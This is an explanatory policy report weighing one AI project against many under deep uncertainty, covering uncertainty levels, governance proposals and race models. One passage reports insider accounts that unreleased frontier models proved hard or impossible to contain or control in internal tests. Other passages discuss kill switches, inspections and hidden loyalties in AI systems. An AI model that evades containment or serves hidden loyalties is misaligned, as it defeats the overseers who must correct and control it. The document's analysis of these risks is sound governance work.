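# Choosing between centralized and distributed AI development when outcomes cannot be forecast

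## The choice between one AI project and many, and what deep uncertainty is

In centralized AI development, one project under one authority builds the most advanced AI in a country, an alliance or the world. In distributed development, several or many independent developers build AI at or near the frontier (the most capable systems at the time). People who favor a single project mostly fear a race, in which rivals move faster and spend less on safety to avoid falling behind, or the spread of dangerous systems to anyone who wants them. People who favor many developers fear what a small group could do with sole control of the technology. A policy that eases one side's fears can easily worsen the other's.

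The idea of a single AI project has had official backing in the United States since at least 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first. The original Manhattan Project was the secret program that built the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites several such references, including the US energy secretary's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and says comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons are now ubiquitous in government rhetoric and policy debate. Some people who don't want a race also support a single project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs". Nobody has yet carried out either plan, so AI development is still distributed, though rather narrowly.

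### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

A few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead AI development. Developers of open-weight models are behind them. These developers publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models. Many of the best open-weight developers are Chinese.

How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones depends on how the gap is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights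 came out on November 4, but the gap has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until the next strong release. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI also compares countries and finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four.

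By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), reports that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed" and that Chinese and American models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. Part of the conflict comes from the units. Stanford's figure for March 2026, an American lead of 2.7%, is a difference in score, and even a small difference can take months to make up. The rest presumably comes from different tests. Months are the more useful unit for the choice between one project and many, because a lead in months is roughly the time a leader could spend on caution before a rival caught up.

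All of these comparisons cover only the models that outsiders can test. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else. By late November, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, others want the companies to stop training new models altogether, and a third proposal is to keep future frontier models for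 internal use. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts of secret systems, although it is public that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the accounts are even roughly right, published rankings understate how far ahead the leaders are. The accounts also suggest that AI could become more concentrated without a merger or a law. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, the number of developers would stay the same, but only a few thousand employees, or fewer, would have access to the most capable AI.

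### Degrees and levels of centralization

So the number of projects only partly determines how centralized AI development is. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, describes a single project that would let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking work people do.) That would be one developer with fairly wide access. Conversely, several nominally separate companies could each work so closely with one government that they kept little independence. Anyone proposing to centralize therefore has to say whether they mean the training of models, the authority to stop it, or the use of the result.

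The level at which AI development is centralized matters as much as the degree. Suppose the United States merged its AI companies into one national project and China did the same. Development would be centralized within each country, but the world would have two rival state-backed projects. Racing between American companies would largely end, while racing between the two countries might ease or get much worse. "Centralization stops the race" can therefore be true of a country and false of the world at the same time, and many disagreements on the subject are between people who are thinking about different levels.

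### From risk to total ignorance

The word "uncertain" is too broad to describe the outcome of such a choice usefully, because it covers both a coin toss and the future of humanity. Discussions of uncertainty usually start with the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the chances can be quantified, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa developed this into three classes, which *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) sets out. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome, as when a passenger pays a posted bus fare. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, those probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

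The third class covers a very wide range of cases. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who use models to advise governments, divides it further. The paper counts any departure from complete determinism as uncertainty. It classifies each case by where in the analysis the uncertainty lies, whether it comes from missing knowledge or from variability in the thing itself, and how deep it is, which the paper calls its level.

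| Level | What the person deciding knows | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes, and sound figures for how often each occurs | An insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash this year but knows fairly well how many will |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, but too little about the mechanism to give any one a probability | A couple buys a house next to a field where the town may one day build a school, a motorway or nothing |
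| Recognized ignorance | That something important is missing; even the list of outcomes has a weak basis | A patient has symptoms that no doctor has seen before |
| Total uncertainty | Not even that there is a question to ask | A parent in the 1930s lets a shoe shop X-ray a child's feet to check the fit |

Luce and Raiffa's "risk" matches the first row and their "uncertainty" the second, so their scale covers only about the top half of the table. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a step between the first two rows for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no exact figure. For example, someone might put a probability between one in ten and one in three and be able to defend both ends of that range.

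Putting a problem on the wrong row can be expensive. The planners of the Channel Tunnel between England and France had passenger forecasts from several studies. Most of those studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response, according to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019). Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the predicted traffic. More careful statistics on cross-Channel travel would not have helped much, because the error came from what the forecasters had left out of the model.

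### Where this choice falls on the scale

Deep uncertainty is the name for the lower part of the table. As Marchau and colleagues use the term, it exists when experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still defines it in nearly the same words. Any one of these three problems is enough, and the choice between one AI project and many has all three.

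The first uncertainty is about how actions lead to outcomes. Pooling a country's computing power in one project might lengthen its lead, giving it more time for caution. But bureaucracy might cancel the gain, and a rival country might respond by pooling its own computing power. Forethought examines these effects for the United States and China and cannot determine whether a single Western project would make the race between them better or worse. This leaves the direction of the effect in doubt, which is worse than doubt about its size. More data about the present would not remove all of this doubt, because the rival's response depends on a decision that people in its government have not yet made.

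People have estimated some of the probabilities. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), one of the more careful recent attempts, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The author says the ranges are wide and the figures rest on gut estimates, some of them fed through a simple model. Such numbers belong, at best, on Mogensen and Thorstad's in-between step.

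People who agree on every fact and probability could still disagree because their values differ. For example, Forethought asks whether one should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to reach AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship.

The core of the problem is therefore best classed as scenario uncertainty, because people can describe the main ways in which one project or many could go well or badly and give reasons for each. Some parts are less uncertain, such as the lag of open-weight models, which has been measured and has a known spread. Recognized ignorance seems the right label for the more uncertain parts, above all the behavior of AI systems much more capable than any that outsiders have studied.

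Not everyone will accept this placement. For such disputes, *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), drawing on later work by Walker and two co-authors, recommends treating a doubt at the deepest level anyone proposes until evidence persuades that person otherwise. The Channel Tunnel example supports some rule of this kind. But applied strictly, the rule would let the most pessimistic person discard real information, including the few things about AI development that people can measure.

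### Why the usual advice seems to stall

The standard advice for choosing under risk is to pick the option with the highest expected value. For each policy, one lists the scenarios, multiplies the value of the policy's result in each scenario by that scenario's probability, and adds up:

expected value of a policy = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × value of the policy's result there)

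For an insurer this works beautifully. To see what happens to it here, cut the problem down to two scenarios. In the first, racing is the main danger, and a single project does better than many developers by some amount G. In the second, the main danger is abuse of concentrated power, and the single project does worse by an amount L. If the first scenario has probability p, the single project has the higher expected value when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as saying

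p > L / (G + L)

When G and L are equal, the dividing line is at 0.5, so two well-informed people who put p at 0.4 and 0.6 reach opposite conclusions from the same rule. If both regard a lasting dictatorship as four times as bad as the harm from racing, L is 4G, the line moves to 0.8, and both reject the single project. If they instead regard the harm from racing as four times as bad, the line drops to 0.2 and both accept it. If the critics are right that centralizing at home would provoke a fiercer race abroad, G could be negative, in which case no value of p favors the single project. Each of these three disagreements can therefore change the answer by itself. The calculation also leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

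Mogensen and Thorstad report that difficulties like these lead analysts of deep uncertainty to conclude that expected value is unhelpful when so little evidence constrains the probabilities. The opposing view also has force, because anyone who picks a policy acts as if some probabilities were right, even if they never write them down. Climate researchers have debated this for decades. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme, whose work the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) discusses, argued that a scenario's probability is meaningful only relative to other specific scenarios. Others replied, according to Marchau and colleagues, that if experts decline to supply probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

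"Stall" is therefore a little strong. The rule still gives a clear answer whenever all the defensible inputs fall on the same side of the line, and we can check whether they do. But there is reason to doubt the inputs. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone who forecast AI progress over the past 18 months expected too little. The political consequences of that progress are surely harder to predict than its speed.

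Decision makers can choose a policy without first settling these disagreements. They can list the policies that somebody could really adopt, trace how each could help or harm, and compare the outcomes under a few scenarios in a table. The table here uses invented numbers for a single national project, open competition and a small licensed group. The next step is to judge how far rough probabilities can settle the choice, and to compare the policy that does acceptably across the scenarios with the one that limits regret and the one that leaves the most room to change course. If these are all the same policy, the choice depends less on the forecast. If they differ, the table shows which assumption the choice depends on, and the people responsible can agree in advance what evidence would make them revise it.

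## The policies that can be chosen

A government that settled on "one project" would still have most of its choices to make, because the question of one or many contains at least five separate decisions:

1. Who trains the models? One organization can do it, or several, and a government can do it itself or pay a company.
2. Who owns the chips? Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized processors, so whoever controls the supply can decide who gets to train at all.
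3. Who holds the weights? Whoever has a copy of these trained parameters can run the model without asking its developer.
4. Who may use the systems? A developer can sell access to the public, limit it to approved customers or keep a model for its own staff.
5. Who can stop them? Somebody may have the power to halt a training run or switch off a model already in use, or nobody may.

Training, access to the weights, and the power to halt development can each be centralized or distributed separately. An open-weight developer trains its model alone and then gives everybody the weights. Dozens of competing companies could train in data centers that two governments can shut down, which is roughly what one of the proposals below recommends. Debates about the number of projects are mostly about who trains, but the dangers people have in mind often depend more on who has the weights or who can halt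 development.

### One national project

Some supporters of a national project want to win a race, as the 2024 commission did. Others want to keep secrets, and argue that private companies can't protect their models well enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping a well-resourced foreign government from stealing model weights may be impossible without state help. The paper examines the extreme case, in which the US government puts all AGI development under its direct control.

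One legal route to centralized development is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities those contracts need. The government could give AI companies contracts and direct so many chips to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without buying any company or banning private training. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

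Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but proposes seven safety features, drawn partly from interviews with experts, to make a centralized project less dangerous. Technical staff would report to the leadership on a fixed schedule, whenever the computing power used for a model (adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, the US system for rushing intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Both staff and leaders could start an emergency pause, and work could not pass certain checkpoints until someone had made the case that the next stage was safe.

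A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of the AI systems' permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another division would track foreign projects and plan for crises, including a power grab from inside the project. There would also be research into how to verify international agreements, and limits on how much of the project's own research AI systems may take over.

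Much of this would be just as useful inside a private company. The board would matter more in a national project, because there would be no researchers at rival developers to object. Its job would also be harder, since its members might have to refuse a president who had set up the project to win.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one neglected part of the comparison, command and control, helpful where it draws attention to the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. The US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies already make similar decisions when they release models. A national project could take those decisions away from company heads, but it might pass them to the president unless something like the expert board had real power.

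The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails when it comes to how the technology is used. A nuclear weapon does its harm when someone launches it, whereas much of the harm from AI would come from people misusing a model after its developer had released it. An AI project would have to decide whether to release each model to the public, a decision the Manhattan Project never had to make about its weapons.

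### An international project

A national project leaves one country in charge. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a multinational project meant to keep the advantages of a monopoly while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

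The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important for making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval, though the project could change that limit as algorithms improved. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models. Those that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

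Votes are proportional to ownership, except that companies that buy shares get no vote. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, all countries in good standing share 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and no decision could pass without its support. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what rules the AI itself must follow, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

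Together the nine founders hold 67%, barely over two-thirds, so if all the other shareholders voted no, the founders would have to be practically unanimous. If later investors supported the United States, it would still need five of the other eight founders. But the draft treaty that comes with the plan mentions only the two-thirds requirement. Under that version, the United States and later investors could together outvote all the other founders, so much of the protection for US allies depends on a clause that is in the summary but not the treaty.

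The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be on US soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. One way to do this is secret sharing, which splits a secret so that reconstructing it takes a set number of the parts. A kill switch would give New Zealand far more power to stop the project than its votes would. The author suspects that the United States wouldn't accept this and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

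Under this plan, other countries would have influence mainly through vetoes. Forethought says that limiting their influence to a few decisions makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The main reason for a monopoly is that it could pause development, and even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. The reason for a coalition is that each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. The United States might agree because it would share the costs and secure its supply of chips, and because the countries that make essential chip equipment could threaten to withhold it.

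The author supports all this only tentatively, worrying mainly that it could lead to slower or worse decisions and more concentrated power than well-regulated private companies would. The author has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because they increasingly believe that ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

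The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" proposal would spread ownership without a new treaty organization. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and with stronger corporate governance, and investors worldwide would be encouraged to buy shares. Much of Bostrom's case is that companies and stock markets already exist, so the arrangement could start soon, which matters if AGI is close.

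Forethought's plan would also let companies and individuals invest, so the larger difference is over control. Forethought's plan would ban rival projects and let allied governments block certain decisions. Bostrom's plan would allow several developers and give foreign shareholders a share of the profits and ordinary shareholder rights, but the host government would still write the rules. People with nothing to invest would also get less from a share offering than from Forethought's reserved 10%.

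### A few companies under common rules

A third design keeps several developers and makes them all follow the same rules. A government licenses the companies that may train frontier models, sets conditions, and revokes the license of any company that breaks them. This is the smallest change from the present arrangement, and some of its support comes from inside the industry. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published an essay that presents a five-part vision for AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

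The United States has tried a weak version of common rules. A 2023 executive order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report its plans and safety test results to the government. The order didn't specify which tests to run, and the government revoked it in January 2025. That left each company to follow its own safety framework. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared these frameworks in 2025, OpenAI's called for new tests with each twofold increase in a model's adjusted computing power, Anthropic's with each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's with each sixfold increase. Common rules would at least set a single threshold.

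Licensing AI developers would depend on effective inspections. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent months preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI systems, with the voluntary cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR staff member writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could black out whatever they liked. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. The staff member still thinks outside audits can go a long way, especially when the auditors work inside the company. A licensing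 law would have to give inspectors the right to ask open questions, or the rules would cover only the dangers that somebody had already thought of.

A group of companies could also agree to pause without any government involvement. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this "Plan C" and offers it as a fallback in case the world can't agree on a pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would spend that time on alignment research, using AI systems close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and release a system they hope is safe just before their rivals caught up. Alexander gives leads of six months and two months as examples and admits that the plan is dangerous. Its weakness as a policy is that the same few companies would choose the members, judge the danger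 and decide when to pause.

### AI 2040's Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a deal between the United States and China. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

The deal starts with controlling the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, also by Alexander, explains why this might be possible between governments that don't trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find about 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the large size of the data centers. All these chips would go into licensed data centers that the other side's inspectors could audit.

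Training would stop during the negotiations, then resume under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. Existing companies on both sides, such as Anthropic and DeepSeek, would still train and sell the models. In the mid-2030s they would pause once the models roughly matched the best human minds, and use them to work on alignment before going further.

Total research transparency is the rule that would most change the number of developers. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders see their experiments, so dozens of companies around the world could catch up. Plan A would still keep the weights of frontier models closed, although arguments about openness usually treat sharing research and releasing weights together. The supplements quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* give two reasons for keeping them closed. A secret project could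 use open weights to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and terrorists could strip the safeguards from an open model and use it to design biological weapons.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the plan, believes the present race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and doesn't expect the leader to slow down alone. The group also considered a complete halt, called Plan S. It would prefer a halt if it expected the deal to last and thought more capable AI would add little to safety research, but it suspects a halt would collapse into another race within a decade or so.

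The METR author on Planned Obsolescence likes the transparency rule because outsiders could find problems they hadn't known to ask about, and anyone could see whether a company was following the rules. Companies would also find it much harder to build secret loyalties into systems that governments rely on. But some of the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project itself expects the leading companies to fight the plan. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the project gets past this opposition in its scenario by assuming that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would.

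In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects to the stockpile of chips that would build up under Plan A. The deal holds back software while the world keeps building data centers, so if it failed, an intelligence explosion could be perhaps ten times faster than without the plan. Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Because companies must publish their research, anyone who broke the deal could use all the banned methods almost at once, and by then many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

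The AI Futures Project answers Davidson's objection with mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would build its new data centers within easy reach of the other, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that neither could keep its chips if the deal broke down. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that the build-up is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious danger, inspection works, and the threat of destruction works. If the threat failed, Davidson's objection would still apply.

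Plan A is much vaguer about how the two governments would decide what to forbid. If one side dislikes some research, Plan A says, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Forethought's plan, by contrast, sets out voting shares and a list of major decisions. Under Plan A, two rivals can each wreck the other's AI industry, and other countries take part as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". It may be hard to do better, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets it be outvoted. But this vagueness seems a more serious problem than any doubt about counting chips.

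Séb Krier, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this a misrepresentation and says "the exact opposite" is true. Both sides have a point, because the plan is detailed about hardware and inspection, which would be hard to change later, but leaves the rules for AI research to be worked out along the way.

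### Wide diffusion

The remaining design has no gatekeeper. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton", one extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who were also the first to succeed, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone can use powerful AI from many sources. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world but still thinks it safer, because many separate systems would check each other. Naam argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments, so anyone who wants to centralize bears the burden of proof.

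The argument depends mostly on this last step, because whoever carries the burden of proof loses when nobody can produce strong evidence either way, which is usually the case under deep uncertainty. The historical record is also less one-sided than Naam suggests. In a comment on the essay, Rod Deyo asked people to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people but assumed that certain decisions were theirs to make, and that good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the leaders had chosen well every time. It also applies to Plan C, but it has less force against a licensing law passed by an elected legislature.

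Large companies have made a more practical case for open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Nvidia has a financial interest in open weights because it sells the chips that users of open models would need. Nobody can stop an open model once people have copied it, and the letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

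*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle way: releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. A developer could then publish a modest model freely and keep a dangerous one closed. Someone would still have to judge the evidence of safety, so even this fairly open policy needs some kind of authority.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes Plan C and favors diffusion instead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) sees little practical difference between that plan and open nationalism, because in both a small group decides that it is the good side and races ahead. He claims only medium confidence in any of this. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes the alternative of spreading defensive AI tools widely so that no organization has a decisive advantage.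 Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions.

That is almost the same safeguard as in Forethought's plan. Forethought wants a monopoly and Buterin is trying to prevent one, so comparing only the number of projects they favor would miss that both think no single organization should hold a complete copy of the most dangerous models.

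Diffusion could also make it less useful to control who trains models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of cheaper, specialized AI agents that pass work to each other. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them, and together they would write a financial report that none could produce alone. No one would have trained the combined system, so a license for large training runs could miss it, as could the international project and any other design that works only by limiting such runs. The paper proposes rules for the markets in which agents deal with each other, including audits, records of each agent's reputation and barriers between the agents and the outside world.

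### The designs compared

The table below compares the designs on the five decisions. The worked example in later sections uses simplified versions of three designs. Its Single project is the national project, its Licensed group is the few companies under common rules, and its Open competition is close to wide diffusion, except that developers may keep their weights closed. Many other combinations are possible. For example, a government could license several companies and also require them to split their weights among allied countries, or it could run a single project and publish the research.

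| Design | Who trains | Who owns the chips | Who holds the weights | Who may use the systems | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Companies under government direction | Government controls the supply, whoever owns them | The project | Whoever the government allows | The president, and an expert board if Congress creates one |
| Forethought's Intelsat plan | One or more hired companies | The project or its founding members | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Members, and other countries in good standing | A two-thirds vote, or founders with kill switches |
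| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Companies | Companies | Customers, within government rules | Company boards and the host government |
| A few companies under common rules | Licensed companies | Companies | Companies | Customers, within the license terms | The regulator, and each company for its own models |
| Plan C | The leading safety-minded companies | Companies | Companies | Company staff during the pause, others after release | The same companies |
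| Plan A | Dozens of companies in many countries | Companies and governments, in audited data centers | Companies | Everyone, up to the agreed limit | The United States and China |
| Wide diffusion | Anyone able to | Anyone | Anyone, once a developer releases them | Anyone | Nobody, once the weights are out |

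## How the number of projects changes the dangers

The number of organizations training frontier models affects safety in several ways, which often work against each other. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined three of them (racing, theft of model weights, and concentration of power) in Forethought's analysis of a single Western project. They define centralizing as merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They conclude that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, and tentatively guess that it would be bad. The number of projects also affects how many people have to be wrong before a mistake does damage, which Hadshar and Davidson discuss less but several formal models cover directly.

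### Racing at home

A single project would have no domestic competitor to lose ground to, so it could spend longer on testing. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but doubt that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project might race each other, and a government could restrain several companies through regulation without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers want safety and can recognize it. Customers can recognize dangerous advice from a chatbot more easily than a hidden loyalty to its maker, so competition for customers probably does least to reduce the worst dangers.

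The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is more pessimistic. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose ability minus safety level is highest builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

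Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains about ε × se/μ. It also loses ε/n, which is the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. At a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, the gain equals the loss. This gives

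s = μ/(en), and a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(en)

and the risk falls to zero once μ reaches en. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team pays for its own recklessness only if it wins. With many rivals it will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the chances of disaster below at an enmity of 0.5. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the widest possible gap in ability when μ is 1, but for only a fifth of that gap when μ is 5.

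| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the danger. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Knowing rivals' abilities also raises the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead.

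AI companies know a good deal about each other's released models but much less about unreleased ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows. Plan A would make companies publish their research, which would move them toward the bottom row. If ability matters a lot, that row is the most dangerous, and Plan A would make development safer overall only if its capability limit and inspectors reduced the danger by more than publication increased it.

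The model assumes that the first team to finish decides everything and that teams can't make deals. In *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses another simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because other arrangements would suit all of them better. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research. Whether such a deal would work depends largely on whether anyone could enforce it. Nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies, so the percentages in the table are useful only for comparing cases.

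One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis thought they had missed the most important effect, that centralizing would make progress much slower. The reader said that nuclear fusion had many projects in the 1960s and people learned quickly, until one faction won most of the government money for its preferred type of reactor. Another reader replied that fusion researchers then lacked materials that today's startups use, such as better magnets, and that the field may have centralized because the problem was hard. A slowdown would please people who think AI is moving too fast but alarm those who want a single project to stay ahead of China.

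### Racing with a rival state

Besides bureaucracy and a matching Chinese effort, Hadshar and Davidson give two more reasons why pooling American computing power might not allow more time for caution. China might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had set up the project to beat China, a pause might be politically impossible, even with a long lead.

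RAND has modeled the race between two countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each country a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, because an accident or a war would hurt everyone. A country facing a cautious rival should then accelerate if

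(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. When c is larger, mutual caution becomes stable because neither country gains by accelerating alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both incur c, and the other can't avoid it by holding back. To reach the better outcome, each government has to trust the other to be cautious.

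National projects could change whether governments stay cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20, c is 20 and x is 0.3. A government that accelerates gains 16 and loses 20, so caution can last. If both governments centralize and become better at accelerating when they want to, x might fall to 0.2. The gain then rises to 24, which exceeds the loss, and caution no longer lasts, although neither government has become more hostile or less worried about accidents. On the other hand, the model assumes that governments control the pace of AI development in their own countries. A government with one project can more easily promise another government to slow down, and keep that promise, than one that has to restrain many private companies. This seems to be one of the better arguments for centralizing, provided that a deal is possible.

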